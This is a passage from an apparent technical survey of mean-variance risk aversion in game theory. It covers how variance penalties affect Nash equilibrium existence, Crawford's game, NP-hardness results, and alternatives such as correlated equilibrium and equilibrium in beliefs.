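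*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* averages first, treating several samples of the payoff matrix as the possible environments and using measures such as CVaR instead of variance. It includes the cell-by-cell construction only for comparison, and proves that averaging first never gives a lower value and sometimes gives a higher one. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* also covers cells with random payoffs, but it fits none of the four constructions because its players compare probabilities instead of subtracting a penalty.

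*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of averaging first in which the opponent replaces the environment as the source of variance. The player averages her payoff over her own mixed strategy for each action the opponent might take, then penalises the variance of that average across the opponent's actions. Mazumdar and colleagues' "aggregate risk aversion" does the same with other measures of risk.

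Slumbers and colleagues illustrate their variant with two cars stuck behind slow tractors. Each car gets 5 if both stay in lane and −50 if both overtake. If only one overtakes, it gets 20 and the other gets 0. The table gives the variance of one car's payoff when the other stays in lane 99% of the time:

| Variance measured | Car stays in lane 99% of the time | Car overtakes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
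| As Slumbers and colleagues do | 0.32 | 47.6 |
| Action by action | 0.73 | 48.0 |
| All at once | 2.77 | 50.1 |

The cautious strategy's risk is nearly nine times as large under one measure as under another, but the same strategy is safer under all three. The cautious strategy also scores higher under each measure once λ exceeds about 0.3.

### When an equilibrium must exist

Cell-by-cell scoring turns the game into an ordinary matrix game with different numbers in the cells, so Nash's theorem applies directly.

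With scoring by action, each action's score is no longer linear in the opponents' probabilities, but Nash's proof from Kakutani's theorem still applies. It requires that each player's set of best responses contain every mixture of its members, and that the scores change continuously with the opponents' strategies. Both conditions hold, since the player's total is still a weighted average of her actions' scores. Liang and colleagues prove existence for two-player games in which one player has two actions, under any continuous way of scoring payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues prove it for any finite game, but only for risk measures that never get worse when payoffs improve. The variance penalty violates that condition, but the argument from Kakutani's theorem still covers it.

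When players score all at once, the objective is convex in the probabilities, meaning that a mixture is never better than the average of its parts. If a player mixes two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the between-cases term in the law of total variance lowers her score by

λ p(1 − p) × (difference between the two mean payoffs)²

Two actions can therefore both be best responses even though every mixture of them is worse. The set of best responses is then not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Dulleck and Löffler contrast this with finance, where spreading money across investments usually reduces variance.

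Averaging first restores the benefit of diversification. An example from *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* has two possible environments. If the opponent plays left, up yields 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while down yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Suppose the environments are equally likely and λ = 1. Each action has a mean of ½ and a variance of ¼, so it scores ¼. An even mixture averages ½ in both environments, so it has no variance and scores ½. The paper itself values a strategy by its lowest expected payoff as the probability of the first environment ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. By that measure, each action is worth 0.3 and the even mixture is worth 0.5.

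The objective is now concave, so a mixture is at least as good as the average of its parts. Every mixture of two best responses is therefore a best response, and the proof from Kakutani's theorem works. Nash's second proof fails because it compares a mixture only with pure strategies, and here a mixture can beat both pure strategies without being the best mixture. If the player chooses up 40% of the time, she scores 0.49. Neither action scores higher by itself, so Nash's procedure would not change her strategy, although an even mixture scores more.

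Mixing differs from holding a portfolio because an investor who splits her money holds both assets, while a player who mixes takes only one action. In the example, a player who mixes evenly still gets either 1 or 0 in a single play, with the same variance of ¼ as before, so averaging first understates the risk of a single play. Averaging first makes sense if the probabilities are real proportions, such as the share of a delivery fleet that takes each route on a day when all the vehicles face the same weather, or if a player repeats the game many times under one draw of the environment.

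### One game, three answers

In the next game, the column player pays the row player, and nothing depends on the environment:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Let λ = 1 for both players. Let p be the probability of up and q the probability of left.

**Cell by cell** and **average first** have no environmental variance to penalise, so the players behave as if they were risk-neutral. The row player expects q from up and 2(1 − q) from down, which are equal at q = ⅔. The column player expects to lose p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, which are equal at p = ⅔.

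**Action by action**, the row player's scores are

up: q − q(1 − q) = q²

down: 2(1 − q) − 4q(1 − q)

They are equal when 3q² − 6q + 2 = 0, or q ≈ 0.423. The column player's scores are

left: −p − p(1 − p)

right: −2(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p)

They are equal when 3p² = 2, or p ≈ 0.816.

The row player chooses up more often than in the risk-neutral game, and the column player chooses right more often, although right exposes her to the larger loss. This happens because each player's dislike of variance changes the other's mixture. Down is risky for the row player, so she is willing to play it only if the column player chooses right more often than before. If only the row player disliked variance, q would still fall to 0.423, but p would stay at ⅔.

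The column player's average loss falls from 0.667 to 0.557. The scores are 0.179 for the row player and −0.966 for the column player, so they no longer sum to zero even though the payments do. Mazumdar and colleagues show, using entropic risk, that such a game may not even be strictly competitive, because a change in one player's strategy can benefit both.

When the penalty is applied **all at once**, the game has no equilibrium. At q = 0.423, up and down each still score 0.179, but their mean payoffs differ (0.423 and 1.155), so mixing them adds variance, and an even mixture scores only 0.045. The row player never has a mixed best response in this game, whatever the column player does, and at every pair of pure actions one player wants to switch.

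The variant used by Slumbers and colleagues has an equilibrium at ⅔ and ⅔, as in the risk-neutral game. A row player who chooses up two thirds of the time averages ⅔ against both left and right, so her variance is zero by their measure, even though her actual payoff can still be 0, 1 or 2.

### How caution changes a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and catching a hare alone. Suppose hunting the stag together gives each player a payoff of 4, hunting it alone gives 0, and catching a hare always gives 3. Under all four constructions, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag and another for both to catch hares, because neither outcome involves any variance. The constructions differ in how confident a player must be that her partner will hunt the stag before she chooses to hunt it too.

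If she believes her partner will hunt the stag with probability q, her payoff from joining has a mean of 4q and a variance of 16q(1 − q). A risk-neutral player hunts the stag if q is above 0.75. If she scores action by action with λ = 0.25, the stag is worth

4q − 0.25 × 16q(1 − q) = 4q²

This exceeds 3 only if q is above 0.866. At λ = 1, the belief she needs rises to 0.948. Cell-by-cell scoring and averaging first leave the required belief at 0.75, because neither includes uncertainty about the partner. When players score all at once, the threshold for choosing stag over hare is also 0.866, but the equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag with that probability disappears.

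The shift also occurs under entropic risk, so it doesn't depend on the faults of variance as a measure. Liang and colleagues' formula for entropic risk gives a threshold of 0.898 at α = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.25.

With a variance penalty, a player in a two-by-two coordination game has a single threshold, as a risk-neutral player does. The difference between the two actions' scores is a quadratic function of q, so it changes sign only once if it is negative at one end of the range and positive at the other. A semivariance penalty can produce several thresholds. In an example from Liang and colleagues, one action pays 1 or 0 and the other can be taken to pay 0.22 or 0.02, each paying the higher amount with probability q. With a penalty weight of 5, the player chooses the first action when q is between about 0.03 and 0.17 or above 0.80, and the second otherwise.

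A higher threshold can also change which equilibrium a population settles on. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies populations that adapt over time and occasionally make random changes. In the long run, risk-neutral populations favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric two-action game, this is the equilibrium where everyone chooses the action that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. More risk-averse populations favour the equilibrium with the best guaranteed payoff, and more risk-seeking populations favour the one with the highest payoff.

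With a hare worth 3, catching hares is already risk-dominant. If a hare were worth 1.8, a risk-neutral player's threshold would be 0.45, so she would hunt the stag with a partner equally likely to do either. At α = 0.5 the threshold would rise to 0.69, and she would catch hares instead.

Slumbers and colleagues found a similar shift in a grid-world stag hunt, where agents could hunt a stag together or gather plants. Agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium caught 28.1 stags on average and gathered 1.1 plants, while agents trained with the variance penalty caught 0.5 and gathered 19.9. The penalty didn't make agents safer when both partners were trained with it. Stags gored them 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.4 for the Nash agents. The penalty was an advantage in mixed pairs, where the Nash agents kept hunting alone and the stag caught them many times.

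Environmental randomness can remove the stag equilibrium. Suppose a joint hunt yields 7 or 1 with equal probability, which keeps the mean at 4 but gives a variance of 9. At λ = 0.25, it scores 4 − 0.25 × 9 = 1.75, less than the 3 from a hare. Even a player who is certain of her partner does better by catching a hare, so hunting stag together is not an equilibrium under any of the four constructions. At this λ, any environmental variance above 4 would have the same effect.

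### When a dominated action is a best response

An action is strictly dominated if another action pays more whatever the opponent does. A risk-neutral player never chooses one, but a player who penalises variance may. In this game, bold always pays the row player at least 2 more than safe:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 3, 1 | 7, 0 |
| **Safe** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let λ = 1, and suppose the column player chooses right with probability ⅜. Bold then has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 3.75, so it scores 0.75. Safe scores 1, so it is the best response, and it remains so whenever the probability of right is between ¼ and ½. Bold would give the row player at least 2 more than Safe whichever column is chosen, but she rejects it because the size of the gain is uncertain.

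An equilibrium can be guaranteed to exist and still not be sensible. Risk-neutral players have only one equilibrium in this game, bold and left. If both players score action by action, there are two more. The row player plays safe with probability ½ in both, and the column player plays right with probability ¼ in one and ½ in the other.

For players who score all at once, Dulleck and Löffler prove that a two-by-two game with a dominated action has no mixed equilibrium, because a player mixes only between actions with the same mean payoff and a dominated action always has a lower mean. They conclude that a difference in variance cannot outweigh dominance. But the proof shows only that the row player won't mix safe, the dominated action, with bold. Safe alone is still her best response when the column player plays right with probability ⅜. If left and right both gave the column player a payoff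 of 1 against safe, he would be willing to keep mixing in that proportion, and there would be an equilibrium in which the row player chose the dominated action every round.

Averaging first can also favour a dominated action if the risk comes from the environment. Suppose a coin toss, rather than the column player, decides whether bold pays 3 or 7. Bold then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so it scores 1, the same as safe. If the row player chooses bold with probability p, her average payoff is 1 + 2p in one environment and 1 + 6p in the other, and her score is

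1 + 4p − 4p²

This reaches its maximum of 2 at p = ½. She plays the dominated action half the time because doing so reduces her exposure to the other action's risk.

A small enough λ prevents all of this. As with a single agent, no player prefers a dominated option if λ is at most 1/(2R), where R is the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. The limit is 1/12 in this game, far below the λ of 1 used here. In the original stag hunt, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, the limit is 1/8. A player with that λ who scores action by action hunts the stag if she is at least 82% sure that her partner will too, compared with 75% if she is risk-neutral.

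## Why a Nash equilibrium may not exist

When a player's variance penalty covers all randomness, it includes the randomness she adds by mixing, which she can avoid by picking a single action. But in games like matching pennies, risk-neutral players reach an equilibrium only by randomising. If no player is willing to randomise, such a game has no equilibrium.

### Why mixing never helps

Fix the opponents' strategies, and suppose that action a gives a player an average payoff of mₐ and an average squared payoff of sₐ. If she plays each action with probability pₐ, her payoff has

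mean = Σ pₐmₐ

variance = Σ pₐsₐ − (Σ pₐmₐ)²

The first term of the variance is linear in her probabilities. The second is minus the square of a linear expression, which is concave, so the variance as a whole is concave. Her score is therefore

Σ pₐ(mₐ − λsₐ) + λ(Σ pₐmₐ)²

This is a linear function plus a convex one, so it is convex. A mixture is therefore never worth more than the average of its parts, or more than the best of them.

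Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, prove the same result from the curvature of a player's score. As she shifts probability from one strategy to another, the second derivative of her score is 2λ times the squared difference between the two means. A mixture therefore scores below the weighted average of its parts unless the means are equal. If they are equal, the mixture's score equals that average, so it can be a best response only if the parts also have the same score, and hence the same variance. In equilibrium, then, a player mixes only between actions with the same mean and variance. Brautbar and colleagues call her variance "saturated" because the other players' randomness already produces all of it.

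Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, warn that variance can cause confusion because it is concave in the probabilities but convex in the payoffs. Suppose an investor splits her money equally between two independent coin tosses, each of which would pay 100 dollars or nothing if she bet everything on it. Her variance is 1,250. If she instead flips a third coin to decide which toss to bet everything on, her variance is 2,500, the same as for either toss alone.

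Fiat and Papadimitriou show that games between players who like variance always have an equilibrium, because mean *plus* variance is concave in a player's probabilities. Their proof makes each player's best response unique by penalizing the squared distance from her current strategy, then applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

### Crawford's game

The economist Vincent Crawford was the first to examine how this reluctance to mix affects Nash's theorem. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) starts from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that someone who likes A and B equally should also be indifferent between A and a coin toss between them. Players who penalise variance violate this axiom.

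Fiat and Papadimitriou credit Crawford with a game of the kind used in the previous section. The column player pays the row player 1 at up and left, 2 at down and right, and nothing otherwise. With λ = 1, the row player's scores depend on the probability of left as follows:

| Probability of left | Up | Down | Even mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.560 | 0.023 | Down |
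| 0.423 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.045 | Up or down, but no mixture |
| 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.063 | Up |
| 0.667 | 0.444 | −0.222 | 0.111 | Up |

A risk-neutral row player switches from down to up when the column player plays left with probability ⅔. At that point every mixture of up and down is a best response, so her response curve passes through every value in between and crosses the column player's. With the variance penalty, she switches at 0.423. Up and down have different mean payoffs there, so an even mixture has a variance 0.134 higher than the average of their variances, and her best response jumps from one pure action to the other.

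Crawford notes that people with such preferences would pay a fee to avoid randomising between options they like equally. A fixed fee lowers the mean without changing the variance, so in this case the row player would pay up to 0.134 to avoid an even coin toss between up and down.

The row player always chooses a pure action, and the column player has a single best response to each of those actions, so only a pair of pure actions could be an equilibrium. At every such pair, at least one player wants to switch, so the two response curves never meet and the game has no equilibrium.

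Making λ small does not produce an equilibrium. If the payment is any positive amount r instead of 2, the two means are equal only when left has probability r/(1 + r), and the variance of down is then r² times the variance of up. So unless r = 1, the row player's two actions never have both the same mean and the same variance, whatever the value of λ. The argument also works if the column player is risk-neutral, because it only requires one player to be unwilling to mix.

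If r = 1 and the column player mixes evenly, the row player gets 1 or 0 with equal probability whether she chooses up, down or a mixture. Her choice doesn't affect the distribution of her payoff, so she is willing to mix. The same is true of the column player. Matching pennies has an equilibrium for the same reason, even though each player's variance when both mix evenly is 1, the largest possible with payoffs of 1 and −1. But if the payoff from one of the row player's two wins is 1.01 instead of 1, her two actions have equal means only when their variances differ (1.010 and 1.000), and the equilibrium disappears.

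Risk aversion alone doesn't cause the failure. Mavronicolas and Monien point out that for some risk-averse players, including those with exponential utility, replacing each payoff with its utility gives an ordinary game in which everyone maximises an expected value, so Nash's theorem applies. In the game with r = 2, exponential utility with α = 2 (which corresponds to λ = 1) gives an equilibrium in which the row player chooses up 89% of the time and the column player chooses left 53%.

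Evidence on whether people dislike randomising is divided. In an experiment by Coombs and Huang, which Crawford reviews, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of those, 41% were consistent with a dislike of randomising and 59% with a preference for it. Players who prefer randomising would have an equilibrium. It is easier to determine whether a trained agent dislikes randomising, because its designer chooses the objective.

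### Pure equilibria survive

If the players' actions fully determine the payoffs, every ordinary Nash equilibrium in pure strategies remains an equilibrium under the variance penalty. Each player's payoff in such an equilibrium is certain, so her variance is zero and her score equals her payoff. She can't raise her mean or bring her variance below zero by switching to any other strategy, pure or mixed, so she can't raise her score.

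The penalty doesn't create new pure equilibria either. If a player could get a higher payoff by switching to another pure action, she would get it for certain, so her score would also rise. The pure equilibria are therefore the same for every λ, even if each player has a different λ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players still defect.

The first half of this argument can fail when the environment is random, as it did in the stag hunt where a joint hunt yielded 7 or 1. But pure equilibria remain easy to find. A mixed strategy never scores higher than the best action in the mix, so we only need to check whether a player gains by switching to another *pure* action. The players' scores at each combination of actions are the adjusted payoffs from the cell-by-cell construction, so both constructions have the same pure equilibria.

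### How often a game has no equilibrium

Crawford's game is not a rare exception, because few games of this kind have mixed equilibria. Brautbar and colleagues point out that if games like Crawford's were rare, changing the payoffs by a tiny random amount would restore an equilibrium, and the problem would have little practical importance.

Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that no player mixes actions at equilibrium if the game is in *general position*, meaning that two actions never give a player the same payoff distribution, whatever mixed strategies her opponents use. This holds whenever all of her payoffs differ. They also assume that players' objectives are strictly convex, so a mixture of two strategies with different payoff distributions is always worth less than the average of the two strategies' values. That average is at most the value of the better strategy, so the player would rather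 play that strategy alone.

The mean-variance objective doesn't quite satisfy this assumption. Mavronicolas and Monien give a counterexample in which the opponent has four actions:

| | Probability 25% | Probability 25% | Probability 10% | Probability 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second action** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |

The payoff distributions differ, but both have a mean of 2 and an average square of 8.125. Their variances are therefore equal, so the player is indifferent between the two actions and every mixture of them.

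For the mean-variance objective, the result relies on a theorem by Brautbar and colleagues. If the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn independently at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the game has no equilibrium in which either player uses a mixed strategy. The theorem also covers players who penalise the standard deviation.

The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. Suppose one player mixes k actions and the other mixes at most k. Equalising the mean payoffs of the first player's actions takes k − 1 equations, and equalising their mean squared payoffs takes another k − 1. The unknowns are the other player's probabilities, at most k − 1 of which are free because they add up to 1. There are at least twice as many equations as unknowns, so a solution requires a coincidence among the payoffs. Brautbar and colleagues express this coincidence as a polynomial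 in the payoffs that must equal zero. If the payoffs are drawn at random, this happens with probability zero.

In the counterexample, the opponent has four actions and so three free probabilities, enough to satisfy the player's two equations. But an equilibrium would also require the opponent's four actions to have equal means and equal variances. This gives six equations in one unknown, the probability that the player chooses her first action.

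Random games therefore have an equilibrium only if they have a pure one. In a random two-player game where each player has n actions, a cell is a pure equilibrium if it is the row player's best in its column and the column player's best in its row. Each of the n² cells meets both conditions with probability 1/n², so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1. For large n, the number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is about 1/e, or 37%. Fiat and Papadimitriou conclude that about this share of all games has no equilibrium when players are risk-averse.

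That estimate depends on the size of the game and on how the payoffs are related. In two-by-two games with independent payoffs, only one in eight lacks a pure equilibrium. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, pure equilibria become rare much faster as the game grows. The chance that a randomly drawn zero-sum game has one falls from 67% for two-by-two games to 4% for five-by-five games. Zero-sum games also lose nearly all their mixed equilibria, because each player considers only how her own choice affects the variance, and she can always reduce it by mixing less. Brautbar and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since both players always have the same variance and, with equal λ, subtract the same amount from their scores.

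Games that people design are not random draws, and they often have tied payoffs. Suppose a player can only win or lose, and a win is worth R more than a loss. If w is her probability of winning, her score (counting a loss as 0) is

Rw − λR²w(1 − w)

As long as λR is at most 1, a player's mean-variance objective never falls as her probability of winning, w, rises, so she ranks her strategies in the same order as a risk-neutral player would. All the ordinary equilibria, including mixed ones, remain equilibria. So an agent trained only on wins and losses can have a moderate variance penalty without eliminating these equilibria.

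*(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations* (Georgiou, Mavronicolas and Monien, 2020) studies two-player games in which costs take only two values. Applied to the variance penalty, its impossibility theorem implies that for any λR above 1 other than 2, some game of this kind has no equilibrium.

### Why approximation does not restore existence

In an **ε-equilibrium**, no player can raise her score by more than ε by changing her strategy. Brautbar and colleagues left open whether such approximate equilibria always exist. Fiat and Papadimitriou observe that a game without an equilibrium has some positive threshold below which it has no ε-equilibrium either.

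For each combination of strategies, there is a largest amount that some player could gain by switching. This amount changes continuously with the strategies, and the set of all strategy combinations is closed and bounded, so the amount has a minimum. If the minimum were zero, the combination that reached it would be an exact equilibrium. Since the game has no exact equilibrium, the minimum is positive.

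In Crawford's game with r = 2 and λ = 1, the threshold is about 0.077. The players come closest to an equilibrium when the row player chooses up about 83% of the time and the column player chooses left about 44% of the time. The threshold is about 12% of the average payment between risk-neutral players, which is 0.667. Fiat and Papadimitriou likewise say that it is easy to find games where the threshold is some 10% of the total value, and they suggest using it to measure a game's instability.

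When λ is small, though, approximate equilibria may be good enough in practice. If the players use an ordinary Nash equilibrium, none of them can raise her mean by switching. The most she can gain is the removal of her whole variance penalty. Her variance is at most R²/4, where R is the difference between her highest and lowest payoffs, so her gain is at most

λR²/4

In Crawford's game with λ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01, and each player can gain only 0.0022 by deviating from the risk-neutral equilibrium. Designers who use a mild penalty and tolerate errors of that size can still treat that equilibrium as approximately stable.

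Errors in the payoffs don't help an equilibrium exist either. Adding a small random error to every payoff almost certainly leaves no two payoffs equal. If a game has a mixed equilibrium only because some payoffs are tied, as in matching pennies, that equilibrium is likely to disappear when players slightly misjudge the payoffs.

### The difficulty of finding out

An ordinary Nash equilibrium always exists, but computing one is hard. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have solutions, such as approximating the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem. With a variance penalty, an equilibrium may not exist. Fiat and Papadimitriou stated that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for two players, meaning that the question is NP-hard and that a "yes" answer can be verified quickly given suitable evidence. NP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness.

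Fiat and Papadimitriou's proof contained gaps and errors. Mavronicolas and Monien reported these, and quote Fiat and Papadimitriou as agreeing but believing that they could repair the proof. Mavronicolas and Monien then used a different construction to prove that the question is strongly NP-hard for two players and any positive λ. Their theorem does not establish completeness.

The construction turns a logical formula into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. The formula has m variables and a set of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several *literals* to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Each player tries to minimize its cost and can name a literal, a variable or a clause, or choose one of two extra actions.

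If both players name literals that don't contradict each other, each pays 1. When a satisfying assignment exists, both can choose evenly among its m literals and pay 1 every time. Neither has any variance, although both are mixing. The other actions punish players who deviate from such an assignment:

- If a player names contradictory literals or leaves out a variable, her opponent can exploit this. For example, naming a variable costs the opponent m if the player names one of its literals and 0 otherwise. This averages 1 if each variable comes up one time in m, but it costs nothing if the variable never comes up.
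- If the literals violate a clause, naming that clause costs 0, so both players would rather name it.
- The two extra actions form a version of Crawford's game. They give the players somewhere else to go when no satisfying assignment exists, and there is no equilibrium there.

The games behind the hardness result can have mixed equilibria only because many of their payoffs are tied. In a two-player game with random payoffs, any equilibrium is pure with probability 1, so it is easy to determine whether one exists. With 100 actions per player, a computer only has to check the 10,000 cells of the payoff table. The hardness result therefore describes a worst case, but the round numbers and repeated scores that create ties are common in designed games.

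Mavronicolas and Monien also prove strong NP-hardness for games with many players and only two actions each. Every player chooses one of two links, such as two machines that process jobs, and her cost is the sum of the loads that she and the others on the same link impose on her. Each player who affects her imposes a larger load on link 2 than on link 1. If one of these players randomises, his presence is equally uncertain on both links, but his larger load on link 2 creates more variance there. She can mix only if the variance is equal on both links, so everyone who affects her must then play a pure strategy. Their choices must also make her average costs on the two links exactly equal, and deciding whether they can is a hard combinatorial problem.

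*Minimizing Expectation Plus Variance* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) shows that some games of this type have a mixed equilibrium under the variance penalty that isn't an ordinary equilibrium. This is possible because an action the player doesn't use may have a better mean but a much larger variance. An ordinary equilibrium can also fail to be an equilibrium under the penalty. *NP-hardness of equilibria in case of risk-averse players* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2018) extends the hardness result for two players to the standard deviation, CVaR and the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides the mean by a quantity that grows with the standard deviation.

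### Mean and second moment as a two-part payoff

Players who penalise variance are a special case of players who have several objectives. In *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) study games in which each outcome gives a player a list of numbers, which a utility function combines into one score. The result depends on whether the player applies the function to each outcome or to the average of her lists.

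One of their examples is an athlete who chooses between running and lifting weights. When the other gym user is running, running gives her 4 units of cardiovascular fitness and 1 of strength per session, and lifting gives her 1 and 4. Her utility is the product of the two. If she scores each session separately, both are worth 4, and so is any mixture. If she scores her average over many sessions, an even mixture gives her 2.5 of each, which is worth 6.25.

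Mixing helps the athlete because her utility function is *quasiconcave*, meaning that the average of two lists is at least as good as the worse one. Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every player scores her average list with a continuous, quasiconcave function.

The mean-variance objective fits the same framework. Let each payoff g count as the pair (g, g²). The average pair then consists of the mean m and the average square s, and the player's utility is

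u(m, s) = m − λ(s − m²)

For a single outcome, this gives g − λ(g² − g²) = g, so a player who scores each outcome separately is risk-neutral. Variance matters only when she scores the average pair. Each action has a point (m, s), and she can reach any point on the line between two actions by mixing them. In Crawford's game, when left has probability 0.423, up is at (0.423, 0.423) and down is at (1.155, 2.309). Both have a utility of 0.179, but an equal mix of the two, at the midpoint of the line, has a utility of only 0.045.

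This utility function is *strictly quasiconvex*, which means that any point between two different points is worse than the better of the two. For such functions, Ropke and colleagues prove that a player mixes only if all the actions she uses have the same average list. Here the list contains the mean and the average square, so this requirement is the saturation condition of Brautbar and colleagues. Ropke and colleagues also show that if the players' utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria are the same whether players score single outcomes or averages. This remains true if some players use one method and some the other.

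Their counterexample shows that the failure isn't peculiar to variance. Each player's utility is the sum of the squares of two numbers:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

If the row player chooses A, only the first entry in her payoff list can be nonzero, and if she chooses B, only the second can. No strategy of the column player makes the two average lists equal, so she never mixes. In pure strategies, she wants to match the column player's choice and he wants to avoid a match, so there is no equilibrium.

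Ropke and colleagues explain such failures by treating every mixed strategy as a single action in a larger game with infinitely many actions. An equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a *pure* equilibrium of the larger one, and games with infinitely many actions need not have one. Players in the larger game could randomise over the original mixed strategies without penalty, because each has a fixed score. But in the original game, choosing a mixed strategy at random is another way of choosing an action at random, so the penalty covers that randomness too.

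## Equilibrium concepts that restore existence

Crawford's game has no equilibrium because a player won't choose her action at random when the variance this adds counts against her. Three changes restore an equilibrium, though each has a drawback. Someone else can do the randomising, the penalty can exclude the variance from her own randomising, or another measure of risk can replace variance.

### Keeping only the opponent guessing

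In a game like matching pennies, a player has to be unpredictable to her opponent but not to herself. Nash's definition uses one mixed strategy to describe both what she does and what others expect of her. Crawford's **equilibrium in beliefs** separates the two. Each player has a belief about how likely the other's actions are, and every action with positive probability under that belief must be a best response for the player who would take it.

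In Crawford's game with λ = 1, the column player believes that the row player chooses up with probability 0.816, and the row player believes that the column player chooses left with probability 0.423. Up and down then both score 0.179 for the row player, and every mixture scores less, so she picks one of the two. The column player doesn't know which one she picks, and given his uncertainty, either action is also optimal for him. These probabilities are the same as in the equilibrium where players score each action separately. Because of this equivalence, an equilibrium in beliefs always exists for players who penalise variance.

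Equilibrium in beliefs coincides with Nash equilibrium when players don't mind randomizing. Crawford also presents it as an answer to the objection that business people don't make decisions by tossing coins, because players in such an equilibrium randomize only if they want to.

The concept doesn't predict what any individual player will do. It also fits repeated play badly, because if the row player always chooses up, the column player will eventually notice and always choose right. The beliefs better describe a large population in which 82% of row players always choose up and the rest always choose down. A developer could create such a population by training many copies of an agent, as long as opponents can't tell which copy they are facing.

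Players also need to arrive at matching beliefs. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players must know about each other, including that each is rational, for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* extends their result to a large class of players who don't maximise expected utility.

### Letting a third party toss the coin

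In a **correlated equilibrium**, a third party draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player her recommended action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her recommendation. Brautbar and colleagues show that a correlated equilibrium exists whenever every player's objective is convex in her own probabilities. The mean-variance objective meets this condition.

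Their proof, which they credit to Crawford, begins with the equilibrium of the game in which players score each action separately. The third party draws each player's action independently from that equilibrium, so a player learns nothing from a recommendation about what the others will do. The recommended action scores at least as well as any other action and, because the objective is convex, at least as well as any mixture, so the player follows it.

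The proof therefore doesn't need any correlation between the players' actions. It works because a player who receives a recommendation has nothing left to randomise. But correlation can make everyone better off, as Brautbar and colleagues illustrate with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

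Risk-neutral players have a mixed equilibrium in which each dares with probability ⅓. With a variance penalty, that equilibrium disappears. At λ ≈ 0.04, there is a correlated equilibrium in which the third party independently tells each driver to dare with probability ¼. There is another in which it tells both to swerve 60% of the time, tells one of them to dare the other 40%, and never tells both to dare. For one driver, the results are:

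| | Chance of a crash | Mean payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral mixed equilibrium | 11% | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Independent recommendations | 6% | 5.06 | 4.56 |
| Coordinated recommendations | 0 | 5.40 | 3.04 |

Under the coordinated recommendations, a driver who is told to swerve can infer that the other will swerve with probability ¾. Swerving then has a mean payoff of 5 and a variance of 3, while daring has a mean of 5.25 and a variance of 9.19, so at this λ both score about 4.88. A driver who is told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and is therefore sure to get 7 by daring.

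The drawback is that players need a trusted third party with a private channel to each of them. There may also be many correlated equilibria, so somebody has to choose one.

Fiat and Papadimitriou give an example in which no correlated equilibrium exists. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the objective in their example isn't convex. Convexity makes a player content with a single recommended action, and without it she may want to mix. In the earlier example of averaging first, up and down each score ¼ and an even mixture scores ½, so whichever action the third party recommends, the player would rather toss a coin. If her opponent has only one action, this game has a Nash equilibrium but no correlated equilibrium.

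### Does a player's own coin count?

Whether a recommendation scheme is a correlated equilibrium depends on when the players compute their scores. In Crawford's game, suppose a third party tells the row player to choose up with probability 0.816 and down otherwise. Once she has heard either recommendation, her score is 0.179. Before she hears it, her payoff also varies with the recommendation itself, which lowers her score to 0.098. At that point she would rather ignore the third party and always choose up. If she tosses a coin herself to decide, the same question arises of whether her score should include the variance from the toss after the coin has landed.

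Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, drop the assumption that a player cares only about the final probabilities of her payoffs, known as the reduction of compound lotteries, and give sufficient conditions for a Nash equilibrium to exist. Under that assumption, a player can't treat her own randomization differently from anyone else's. Without it, her willingness to randomize can depend on the order in which she imagines the random draws. She may be willing if she imagines her own draw coming first, because only the risk of the chosen action then remains. If she imagines that her opponent has already moved, her own draw is the last source of uncertainty, and she still has a reason to avoid it.

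The argument for ignoring the risk from a player's own coin toss is that this risk is gone once the coin lands. A player who has drawn "up" faces only the risk of playing up. Since she likes any action she might draw as much as any other available to her, she has no reason to avoid randomizing.

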